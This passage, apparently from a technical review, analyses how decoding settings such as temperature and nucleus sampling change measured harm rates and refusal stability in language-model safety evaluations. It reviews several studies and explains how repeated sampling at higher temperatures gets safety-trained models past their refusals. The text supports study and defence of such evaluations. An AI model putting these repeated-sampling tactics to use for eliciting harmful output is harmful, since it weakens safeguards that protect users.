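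Temperature also can't correct the order of the answers. Suppose 50% of people choose answer A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C, while a model gives these answers probabilities of 90%, 2% and 8%. Raising the temperature applied to these three probabilities shrinks A's lead, but C always stays ahead of B. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves in general that temperature can't change the order when it is applied to the probabilities of whole answers. Even if some temperature makes the model's answers as varied overall as people's, the mixture can still be wrong.

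Banayeeanzade and colleagues distinguish two obstacles. The first is that the model puts most of the probability on a few valid tokens and very little on the other valid ones. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that using temperature alone to avoid nearly all invalid outputs removes at least about half the variety at every step with more than one valid token. After ten such steps, the model effectively covers no more than about a thousandth of the valid answers.

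The second obstacle is that valid tokens can rank below invalid ones. When Qwen3.5-35B was writing a story, valid tokens were mixed with invalid ones far down the ranking, so any cut-off either excluded many valid tokens or let in many invalid ones.

A model can rank the valid tokens correctly and still produce too little variety or invalid answers if the cut-off is in the wrong place. For the task of naming a random US state, Banayeeanzade and colleagues gave a cut-off rule the exact number of valid tokens at each step, and Llama-3.1-8B then reached full variety without producing invalid answers. All the valid tokens were at the top of its ranking, so once the rule had removed everything else, a high temperature could even out their probabilities. This shows that low-probability answers can be recovered in principle. Top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p failed because they didn't identify where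 the valid tokens ended.

Changing the prompt can increase variety where sampling settings don't, because it changes the model's distribution itself. Zhang and colleagues kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, which brought three leading models roughly up to the human level of variety. A general instruction to give unique answers helped only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request. Under the strongest, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

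Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes during generation alone can't fix the loss of diversity. Their experiment supports only part of that claim. Turning off the model's reasoning restored almost none of the variety, but they did not compare different temperatures or values of p in their main tests.

### How much can a benchmark score move between runs?

Benchmarks usually report the share of questions a model answers correctly. If the model answers question i correctly with probability cᵢ and the draws are independent, the standard deviation of the score on n questions is

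SD = √(Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)) / n.

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the sum. Suppose a model scores 70% on average on 100 questions. If it always gets 60 right, always gets 20 wrong and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 20 right, the standard deviation of its score is 2.2 percentage points. If it has a 70% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation is 4.6 points.

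The Olmo version that answers directly solved 81.2% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, on an average attempt, and 98.2% at least once in 16 attempts. It therefore solved many problems on some attempts but not others. For an average of 81.2%, the formula gives an upper limit of 3.1 points on the standard deviation of a single run. The reasoning version averaged 87.7%, which gives a limit of 2.6 points. These limits are calculated rather than measured, and the true standard deviations will be lower if the model solves some problems every time.

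Even so, a gap of two or three points between single runs at different settings could be due to chance. Averaging 16 independent runs divides the standard deviation by four, so its upper limit for the first model would fall from 3.1 points to about 0.8. On a test of only 50 questions, like the ones La Rosa used, the upper limit for a single run is 7.1 points when accuracy is near 50%.

Greedy decoding makes every cᵢ either 0 or 1, so the formula gives a standard deviation of zero. The score can still differ from the model's average under sampling, because greedy decoding gives only one answer to each question. Karouzos and colleagues saw a related effect on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Taking the most common of 16 answers lowered accuracy for every model they tested, because that answer was often the misconception.

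### Why temperature 0 can still give different outputs

In practice, even greedy decoding may not give the same text twice. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. The post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1.

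Two identical requests can give different results because other people are using the server, according to an explanation Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, gave in September 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the batch size varies with traffic. A different batch size can change how the program groups its additions, which slightly changes the logits. Many people had blamed parallel processing, in which parts of a calculation finish in an unpredictable order, but the company argued that this is not the main cause.

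The changes are tiny, but when the top two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks the other token, which affects the rest of the text.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a blog article about the work, 1,000 runs of one prompt at T = 0 produced 80 different texts. The lab then replaced the operations that caused this with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. Any difference in wording made a text count as different, so we don't know how many of the 80 differed in meaning.

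Consistent results take more computing time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a program for running models, when it uses such operations. LMSYS puts the slowdown in the lab's own version at 61.5%. In this mode, SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, which makes sampling at higher temperatures repeatable. A seed alone can't guarantee repeatable sampling, because the batch size can still change the logits.

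## Why does the same model show a different harm rate under different settings?

Decoding settings can raise or lower a model's harm rate, the share of its outputs that a judge counts as harmful. They can also make a harmful answer impossible, so a test never finds it even though the same model would give it to someone using other settings.

### Defining the rates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write a system's response as a function of the prompt and a configuration φ. Their φ includes the temperature, the rule for cutting tokens and the length limit, along with the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request). Here, φ will stand for the decoding settings only. Let Q(y | i, φ) be the probability of response y to prompt i under those settings, and let J(i, y) be 1 if the judge counts the response as harmful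 and 0 otherwise. The per-prompt harm probability is

qᵢ(φ) = Σ Q(y | i, φ) × J(i, y), where the sum runs over every possible response y.

The single-response rate is the average of q over the n prompts in a test:

R₁(φ) = (1/n) Σ qᵢ(φ), where the sum runs over the prompts.

The any-of-K rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of K sampled responses is harmful. If the draws are independent, the chance that all K responses to a prompt are harmless is (1 − qᵢ)ᴷ, so the expected any-of-K rate is

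R_K(φ) = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ(φ))ᴷ].

Papers often call both of these the attack success rate, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that many don't make clear which one they computed.

The settings affect these formulas only through Q. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines a text generator as a model paired with a decoding rule, and calls the tokens removed by the rule "unreachable". A harm rate describes a model and decoding rule together, tested on a particular set of prompts and scored by a particular judge.

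The choice of prompts can greatly affect the measured harm rate. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. The original study had reported single-response rates of 31% to 52% on this set, depending on the model. They checked the ten prompts about political activities against the usage policy they were meant to violate. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

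The harm rate also depends on how the judge defines harm. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), a judge model sorted Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 876 harmful prompts into refusals (83.1%), partial answers (10.9%) and full compliance (5.9%). The harm rate is 5.9% if only full compliance counts as harmful, and 16.8% if partial answers count as well.

Readers can account for these choices only if they know about them. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), most papers that measure how often attacks on models succeed neither fix nor report the temperature.

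### A refusal example

Suppose a model can begin its answer to a harmful request with one of two tokens. The first has probability 0.96 and always leads to a refusal. The second has probability 0.04 and leads to compliance. Half of the compliant answers are harmful, and the rest are too vague or mistaken to be harmful. Under full sampling, q is 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%.

At p = 0.95, the refusing token alone reaches the threshold, so nucleus sampling removes the compliant token and q is exactly 0. A tester could draw a million responses and see only refusals, while someone running the same model at p = 1 would get a harmful answer about once in 50 tries. In this example, at T = 1, q is 0 for any p up to 0.96 and 2% for any higher p.

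Temperature changes q more gradually. The refusing token is 24 times as likely as the compliant one at T = 1, about 94 times at T = 0.7, and about 8 times at T = 1.5. The table gives the results, assuming half of the compliant answers are harmful at every temperature. The last column shows the results with the two openings' probabilities swapped.

| Settings | Probability of the compliant opening | q | q with the probabilities swapped |
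|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 4.0% | 2.0% | 48.0% |
| T = 1, p = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| T = 0.7, no cut | 1.1% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| T = 1.5, no cut | 10.7% | 5.4% | 44.6% |
| T = 1.5, p = 0.95 | 10.7% | 5.4% | 44.6% |

At T = 1.5, setting p to 0.95 no longer excludes the compliant token, because the refusing token's probability is only 0.893. The same is true at any temperature above about 1.08, where the refusing token's probability drops below 0.95. If a tester kept p at 0.95 and raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, q would rise from 0 to 2.6%.

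### When compliance is the more likely answer

With the probabilities swapped, the model complies 96% of the time under full sampling, and q is 48%. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 now removes the refusal, so the model always complies and q rises to 50%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 makes refusals more common and lowers q to 44.6%.

Truncation and low temperatures thus favour whatever the model already does most often, whether that is safe or harmful. Models with good safety training refuse most harmful requests, so these settings will usually make them look safer. That fits the results in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), where harm rates tended to rise with temperature, p and k. On harmful requests that a model usually complies with, low settings can make it look more dangerous.

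The cut can change q for every prompt in a test without changing the average. If half of the prompts behave like the original example and half like the swapped one, the single-response rate is 25% both under full sampling (the average of 2% and 48%) and at p = 0.95 (the average of 0% and 50%).

### How realistic is a single deciding token?

The example assumes that the first token determines whether the model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". That figure is the share of answers across all the prompts, not the probability the model gave those words on each prompt.

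They also compared the probabilities that post-trained models and their original versions gave to each token in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed most in the first few tokens. In another test, they made the original models, which had no safety training, begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. The opening words therefore strongly influenced the rest of the answer, at least in these models from 2023 and 2024.

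The opening of a real response is more complicated than a choice between two tokens. "I cannot" and "I can" both start with "I", so the choice between refusing and complying may come at the second or third token. The probability of complying may also be spread over several tokens, and the nucleus may keep some and exclude others. In models that reason before they answer, the choice may come during the reasoning, long before the first word the user sees.

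Harm can also begin later in an answer. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes models that refuse briefly, then produce unsafe text. Suppose 1% of answers that open with a refusal turn harmful later, through tokens that stay in the nucleus. Under full sampling, q is then 2% plus 0.96%, or about 3%. At p = 0.95, q is 1% instead of 0. The cut still lowers the rate, but a large enough sample would now show that the model can give harmful answers.

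The example applies the settings only to the opening of the answer. In practice, they also affect every later token, so they may change the share of compliant answers that are harmful.

### From one response to many

If q is 2% for a prompt, the chance of at least one harmful response in 100 independent responses is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. In the refusal example at T = 0.7, where q is 0.5%, that chance is 41%. At T = 1.5, it is 99.6%. With T = 1 and p = 0.95, it is 0 for any number of responses.

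The formula holds only if the draws are independent. Greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, apart from the rounding effects described in the last section, so its any-of-K rate is almost the same as its single-response rate. Repeating a request with the same seed adds no information either.

Widely used systems answer so many requests that they can still produce harmful outputs regularly when q is tiny. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It will produce one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Estimating such small probabilities takes special methods, which a later section covers.

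Two settings can have the same single-response rate and very different any-of-K rates. Suppose the single-response rate is 20% under both. Under the first setting, the model always gives a harmful answer to a fifth of the prompts and never to the others, so the any-of-49 rate is also 20%. Under the second, each response has a 20% chance of being harmful, whatever the prompt. The chance of 49 harmless responses in a row is 0.8⁴⁹, or about one in 56,000, so the any-of-49 rate is nearly 100%.

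For a given average, the any-of-K rate is lowest when every q is either 0 or 1 and highest when every prompt has the same q. Raising the temperature tends to move a model from the first case towards the second, because it makes the less likely behaviour more common on each prompt. Raising the threshold p has the same effect in the mixed test above, where the average stays at 25% but the any-of-100 rate rises from 50% at p = 0.95 to 93% under full sampling. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this pattern in two Llama 2 chat models, whose single-response rate stayed near 20% under most settings while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, k and p.

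Most real tests fall between the extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of q across prompts with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β). They prove that, for large K, the share of prompts without any harmful response shrinks roughly in proportion to K^(−α). A small α means that many prompts have a q very close to 0, and the any-of-K rate then grows slowly. All four sets of prompts in this table have a single-response rate of 2%:

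| How q varies across prompts | Any-of-10 | Any-of-100 | Any-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every prompt | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1, β = 49 | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.2, β = 9.8 | 13% | 39% | 61% |
| 1 for one prompt in 50, 0 for the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Feng and colleagues found that α was often below 1 in their tests. Putting the average q into the single-prompt formula would then overstate the any-of-K rate, because this treats all the prompts as equally risky. They also found that rankings can change with K. When they compared two methods of generating test prompts for GPT-4.1-mini, the method with the lower single-response rate had the higher any-of-15 rate.

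Some published figures combine repeated sampling with a search over settings. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that counted a prompt as a failure if the best of 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings, was harmful. If a prompt has a q of 1% under every setting, the chance of at least one harmful response among the 392 is 98%. We can't compare such a figure with a single-response rate or use it to tell whether any setting is riskier than the others.

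### Incoherent answers

A high temperature can make compliant openings more common, but it also makes tail tokens more likely, and these can turn the rest of the answer into nonsense that is of no use to someone seeking dangerous help. Suppose that at T = 1.5 this reduces the share of compliant answers that are harmful from a half to a fifth. In the refusal example without a cut, q is then 10.7% × 0.2 = 2.1%, about the same as at T = 1. The harm rate could therefore rise with temperature at first and then fall as the text breaks down.

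Larsen may have seen the start of such a fall. Across four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at T = 1.0, the highest of the four temperatures tested. Larsen suggests that this could reflect less coherent answers rather than safer behaviour. That is plausible for Llama 3.1 8B, which was already losing accuracy at that temperature in La Rosa's tests, but less convincing for models that remain coherent there. A higher temperature can also reduce compliance on requests that a model usually answers, as in the swapped example.

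Whether nonsense counts as harm depends on the judge. When Angell and colleagues tested for flattery and made-up facts, they had a judge model score each response from 0 to 100 for coherence and for the unwanted behaviour, and counted only responses that scored at least 50 on both. Without a coherence requirement, a judge can misclassify broken text as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that flagged responses containing only special tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text. The researchers who used it had to filter those responses out. With such a judge, the measured harm rate could keep rising with temperature after the real rate had started to fall.

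### Judge errors

The refusal example assumed a judge that makes no mistakes. For a real judge, let h be the true share of harmful outputs under the settings φ. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. The measured rate is, on average,

measured rate = TPR × h + FPR × (1 − h).

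Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both produce harmful output 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's outputs correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful outputs (the TPR) and 16% of its harmless ones (the FPR), compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. The same gap could appear between two settings of one model if one setting's outputs are harder for the judge to assess.

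When harm is rare, false positives can make up most of the measured harm rate. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. In the refusal example, the measured rate would be 2.8% under full sampling, where the true rate is 2%, and 1% at p = 0.95, where the true rate is 0. Repeated sampling creates more chances for false positives. If the judge's errors were independent, it would flag at least one of 100 harmless responses for 63% of prompts. Errors on nearly identical refusals are probably not independent, because the judge is likely to make the same decision about each.

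Settings change the style of outputs as well as their content, and several studies show that style can affect a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote responses as stories. Human verdicts hardly changed, but the judges missed more of the harmful responses. The share missed rose by 24 percentage points for the judge from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and by 20 and 12 points for two others. If 20% of outputs are harmful, missing another 24% of the harmful ones lowers the measured rate by almost 5 points. Rewriting the responses as bullet points made all the judges slightly more accurate.

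*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that apologetic wording sways most of the language models it tested as judges. This could matter for answers that open with an apology and then comply, since the sampling settings affect how often a model produces them. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a stricter test, which added fixed text before or after 600 otherwise unchanged responses. The added text had little effect on most of the eight judges, although a few had specific weaknesses. Text that changed only the tone flipped at most 2.1% of verdicts, even for the vulnerable judges.

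A judge's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the response. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the HarmBench judge's accuracy on responses to plain requests ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. A judge this unreliable could hide a real difference between settings or create a false one.

These experiments changed the style or the model, not the decoding settings, so they don't show how much judge error a change in temperature or p would cause. One likely cause of such error is a change in response length. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured harm rates fall as models write longer responses, and they suspect that judge errors vary with length. Nucleus sampling can change length because it sometimes removes the token that ends the text.

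## What have experiments found when the settings were varied?

RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from 2020, scored a language model by the most toxic of 25 continuations drawn for each prompt with nucleus sampling. This score rises when typical continuations become more toxic, but also when the 25 continuations become more varied, and a test with a single decoding rule can't separate the two causes. Later experiments varied the settings and got seemingly contradictory results. Depending on the study and model, a higher temperature raised the harm rate, left it about the same or lowered it.

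### A grid of 49 settings

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that varying the decoding settings makes open models give harmful answers more often. Chouldechova and colleagues wanted to know how much of that increase came from the settings and how much from counting a prompt as a failure if any of many responses was harmful. They reused the original experiment's 100 prompts and 49 decoding configurations on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They drew 49 responses to each prompt under each configuration, up from eight in the original, for a total of about 240,000 responses per model. For every configuration, they calculated how often a single response was harmful and how often at least one of the 49 responses to a prompt was harmful.

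For the 13-billion-parameter model, the single-response rate stayed near 20% under nearly every configuration and changed only at the highest temperatures. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, with k and with the threshold p. Each single-response rate is fairly precise because it is based on 4,900 responses. At a rate of 20%, the random draws add a standard deviation of at most about 0.6 percentage points.

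The two rates diverged because, as the temperature rose, the per-prompt harm probability, q, fell for many prompts but rose from practically zero to slightly above it for others. Suppose that at a low temperature two prompts out of ten always get a harmful answer and the other eight never do. At a higher temperature, q drops to 90% for the two and rises to 2.5% for the eight. The average is 20% both times, but the any-of-49 rate goes from 20% to about 77%.

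Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the harm rate rises because varied sampling is combined with many attempts, not because of the settings themselves. They say this partly contradicts Huang and colleagues, who had claimed that some settings make a model more vulnerable even on a single response. The conclusion fits the larger model better than the smaller one, whose single-response harm rate climbed more steeply with temperature. That climb, which they show in a chart but mention only in the caption, means that temperature can matter for single responses too.

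They also tried the set of 160 prompts described in the last section. The single-response rate again changed little across configurations, but more prompts had a measurable chance of a harmful answer at higher temperatures. At T = 2, the 7-billion-parameter chat model gave at least one harmful response in 50 tries to 83% of these prompts. That figure is hard to interpret because many of the prompts aren't clearly harmful, and because some of the flagged responses may have been noise, which is common at T = 2.

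### How often does the verdict change?

Larsen measured how often the same prompt gets a different verdict when only the temperature or the random seed changes. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four post-trained open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, with five seeds at each temperature. This produced 20 responses per prompt for each model, or 70,080 in total. Larsen set p to 1 and switched off top-k, so no tokens were cut from the distribution.

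A judge model classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its 20 responses were not all in the same category. The share of prompts that flipped ranged from 18% for Gemma 3 to 28% for Qwen 3. Larsen describes these as prompts that a model refuses under some configurations and complies with under others, but a change from refusal to a partial answer also counts as a flip.

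A flip rate is also very sensitive to judge errors, because a single verdict that differs from the other 19 creates a flip. A judge that misread 1% of responses at random would produce flips on 18% of prompts even if the model never changed its behaviour. Real errors are less random, but the choice of judge did affect the flip rate, which for Llama 3.1 8B was 32% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 27% with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

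The prompts with the most varied verdicts were mainly requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics. Prompts containing obviously harmful keywords were slightly more stable (correlation 0.18). A flip rate of 28% therefore doesn't mean that a model sometimes gives dangerous help on 28% of dangerous requests.

Larsen also defines a Safety Stability Index, the share of a prompt's responses that fall in the most common category. If 16 of 20 responses are refusals, the index is 0.8. The average index fell from 0.951 at T = 0 to 0.896 at T = 1. These two figures appear to describe Llama 3.1 8B alone.

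A model can have a high index without being safe, since a model that always complied would score 1. Gemma 3 was the most stable of the four over all 20 responses, with an index of 0.965, but it refused least often, in 78.5% of its responses. Qwen 3 refused 92.5% of the time and had an index of 0.938.

### Why isn't the index 1 at temperature 0?

Greedy decoding does not use the seed, so five runs at T = 0 should give five identical responses and an index of exactly 1. Larsen suggests that rounding on graphics processors may explain the shortfall, but did not test this. Chouldechova and colleagues did see such effects. When they set k to 1, which should be the same as greedy decoding, some prompts got different texts on different runs. In the example they print, however, the two texts differ by only a few words and mean nearly the same thing.

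Larsen's figures imply larger changes than that. With five responses, the index can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4. Larsen reports 9.5% at T = 0, once as the share of prompts that flipped and once as the share that were unstable, which elsewhere means an index below 0.8. If only 9.5% of prompts had flipped, their average index would have to be 0.48 to bring the overall average down to 0.951. More than half of those prompts would then need responses split two, two and one across the three categories, which is hard to believe.

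On the other reading, which easily fits the average, at least two of the five greedy responses fell outside the most common category for almost one prompt in ten. Rounding could cause this if the model often gave refusing and answering nearly equal probability. The judge may also have given different verdicts on slightly different wordings, or the runs may have differed in some way that Larsen did not record. Until someone compares the texts themselves, the 0.951 is better treated as a baseline for the whole procedure, including the judge, than as a property of greedy decoding.

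The same procedure produced both figures, so the drop from 0.951 to 0.896 still shows that verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. This doesn't mean the outputs were more harmful, since full compliance was lowest at T = 1.

### One response or a thousand

In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) mostly study prompts altered to defeat a model's safety training, but an appendix covers unaltered prompts. For that experiment, they sampled up to 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts from the HarmBench safety benchmark, without top-k or nucleus sampling. A judge model called StrongREJECT scored each response from 0 to 1, and they counted scores above 0.5 as harmful.

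The table gives the percentage of prompts with at least one harmful response. Each column heading is the number of responses sampled to the same unchanged prompt. Where a cell has two values, the first is for T = 0.7 and the second for T = 1.

| Model | Greedy, 1 | Sampled, 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 12 / 12 | 31 / 31 | 44 / 56 | 61 / 71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 | 7 / 7 | 19 / 16 | 32 / 35 | 45 / 51 |
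| Llama 3 8B with an added defence | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 9 / 13 |
| Llama 2 7B with extra safety training | 0 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 5 | 9 / 9 |

Greedy decoding has only one column because repeating it should give the same response, so the rate for Llama 3.1 8B would stay near 16% however many times a tester asked. Sampling at T = 1 started lower, at 12%, but reached 71% after 1,000 responses. Greedy decoding therefore made this model look slightly worse than sampling did in a test with one response per prompt, but much better than it would look to anyone who could sample repeatedly.

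The first of those differences amounts to four prompts out of 100 and may be due to chance. When Beyer and colleagues pooled all their experiments, including those with altered prompts, 16.4% of greedy responses and 14.1% of individual sampled responses were harmful. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Their tests therefore provide weak evidence that a greedy response is slightly more likely to be harmful than a single sampled response, and no evidence that it is less likely to be.

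Llama 3.1 8B's results at T = 0.7 and T = 1 resemble those of the larger Llama 2 model. Its single-response rate was the same at both temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 100 tries rose from 44% at T = 0.7 to 56% at T = 1. The risk was also very uneven across prompts. Within ten tries, 31% of prompts had a harmful response, whereas 72% would have had one if every prompt had the same 12% chance on each try. The two models with added protection stayed at or below 13% even after 1,000 responses, so the protection made a far larger difference than the temperature did.

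Judge errors could inflate the right-hand side of the table, since one false alarm in 1,000 responses is enough for a prompt to count as producing harmful output. Two people graded 400 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged across the wider study. They agreed that the response was harmful in 59% of cases for flagged greedy responses, and in 54% for responses that were the only flagged one in a batch of samples. When a prompt has several flagged responses, judge errors affect the any-of-K rates less than these figures suggest, because all of the flagged responses would have to be false alarms. Most of Beyer and colleagues' runs with repeated sampling had several, but those runs included altered prompts, which produce more harmful responses than plain ones.

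They also raised the temperature to 2 for Llama 3.1 8B. The any-of-1,000 rate peaked near T = 1, then dropped sharply as the text became incoherent. This is consistent with a high temperature first making compliance more common and then making the answers useless. Chouldechova and colleagues, by contrast, measured a rate of 83% at T = 2. The two studies used different models, and La Rosa's accuracy tests showed that Llama 3.1 8B loses coherence at unusually low temperatures. They also used different judges, and StrongREJECT was designed to avoid false alarms. None of these studies ran both judges on the same high-temperature responses, so we can't tell which difference matters more.

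### Nine models and 989 prompts about finance

The models discussed so far had at most 13 billion parameters. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested nine open models with up to 72 billion, including some that reason before they answer. The 989 adversarial prompts concerned financial misconduct such as insider trading and insurance fraud. A response counted as harmful if at least two of three judge models classified it as giving usable instructions. The judges also assessed any reasoning that the model wrote out, so a response could count as harmful even if its final answer was a refusal.

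The table gives the percentage of prompts with a harmful response at each temperature, and the change from T = 0 to T = 1 in percentage points.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 79.1 | 84.1 | 82.5 | +3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.4 | 89.8 | 90.1 | +2.7 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7 | 92.2 | 94.2 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4 | 59.6 | 61.1 | +1.7 |
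| domyn-small-9B | 87.9 | 88.3 | 88.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5 | 88.7 | 89.1 | +0.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.3 | 53.6 | 53.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.9 | 86.3 | 86.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.7 | 85.5 | 84.2 | −2.5 |

Dimino and colleagues call Qwen2.5-32B "markedly temperature-fragile", which is a strong description of a 2.7-point change. If they sampled one response per prompt, that model's rate at T = 1 would have a standard deviation of up to about 1 point from random sampling alone. The rises for Qwen2.5-32B, Olmo and the smaller Nemotron are probably real, while the four changes below 1 point could easily be noise. Rates rose in eight of the nine models, which is more than one would expect if temperature had no effect, though the typical rise is small.

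They also argue that higher temperatures make harmful answers more severe, citing a score that gives credit for safe alternatives and deducts points for harmful answers according to severity. For Qwen2.5-32B, the score fell from −0.318 to −0.330. But the score also falls when harmful answers become more frequent, even if they are no more severe. At T = 0, the average deduction for a harmful answer from this model was roughly 0.36 points, so a rise of 2.7 percentage points in the share of harmful answers would lower the score by about 0.010. That is most of the 0.012 drop, which leaves little sign of greater severity.

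Changing how the test was run had a much larger effect than any change of temperature in the table. In a second experiment at T = 0, another model continued the conversation for up to five rounds and adapted its messages to the earlier responses. The share of prompts with a harmful response from Nemotron-3-Nano-30B rose from 53.3% to 95.9%.

### Reasoning models and the meaning of "harmful"

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* covers six reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen3 and Skywork families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It uses a broader definition of harm, in which the harm rate is the share of malicious prompts that a model fails to refuse, as classified by a judge model. A rambling or incoherent answer could therefore count as harmful if it contains no refusal.

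The study mainly tested a training method that makes a model decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. On one set of 313 prompts, that training cut the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's failure rate from 66.0% to 5.4%. This effect was much larger than any effect of temperature on single-response rates in the other experiments, as was also the case with the protected models of Beyer and colleagues.

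### Why do the results point in different directions?

The experiments with a clear temperature comparison differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Open models tested | Responses per prompt at each setting | What counted as harmful | Single-response rate at higher temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Llama 2 chat, 7 and 13 billion parameters | 49 | Flagged by a small classifier | Mostly flat for the larger model, rising for the smaller |
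| Larsen | Four, 7 to 12 billion | 5 | Full compliance | Lowest at T = 1 |
| Beyer and colleagues | Four, 1 to 8 billion | Up to 1,000 | Score above 0.5 | No clear change up to T = 1 |
| Dimino and colleagues | Nine, up to 72 billion | Apparently 1 | Two of three judges agreed | Slightly higher for eight models, lower for one |

Much of the disagreement disappears when any-of-K rates are separated from single-response rates. Chouldechova and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues both computed any-of-K rates for large K, and in both studies these rates rose with temperature up to about T = 1 on the models without added protection. The mixed results are all for single-response rates.

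For single responses, whether greedy decoding raises or lowers the rate of harmful output depends on how q is spread across the prompts. Greedy decoding tends to turn a q above one half into 1 and a q below one half into 0. As a simplified example, suppose that 16 of 100 prompts have a q of 70% and the other 84 have a q of 1%. Sampling would then give a harmful response 12% of the time, while greedy decoding would give one for all 16 prompts in the first group, or 16% of the time. The q values are invented, but the resulting rates match those of Llama 3.1 8B in the HarmBench test. Greedy decoding can therefore produce the higher rate even on a model that refuses most prompts.

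The finance results fit the same account. At T = 0, Qwen2.5-32B gave a harmful response to 87.4% of the prompts. Raising the temperature can only lower the rate on those prompts and only raise it on the remaining 12.6%. Since the overall rate rose by 2.7 points, the harmful responses must have been close to certain and the refusals less so. If the model had kept giving harmful responses to every prompt in the first group, about a fifth of its refusals would have become harmful responses.

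Qwen3-8B, by contrast, gave fewer harmful answers at higher temperatures. Dimino and colleagues suggest that random noise disrupts the coherence a small model needs to produce a harmful answer. That may be right, but if the model was less certain when it complied than when it refused, a higher temperature would lower the rate even if every answer stayed fluent. Counting how many of the lost harmful answers became clear refusals and how many became muddled text would settle the question.

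The definition of harm similarly affects the measured rate. Larsen counted only direct, full compliance, so the rate falls when answers become vague or garbled. The same change raises the rate if harm is defined as failure to refuse. At high temperatures, the two rates could therefore move in opposite directions on the same set of responses.

### How much of this evidence is about p?

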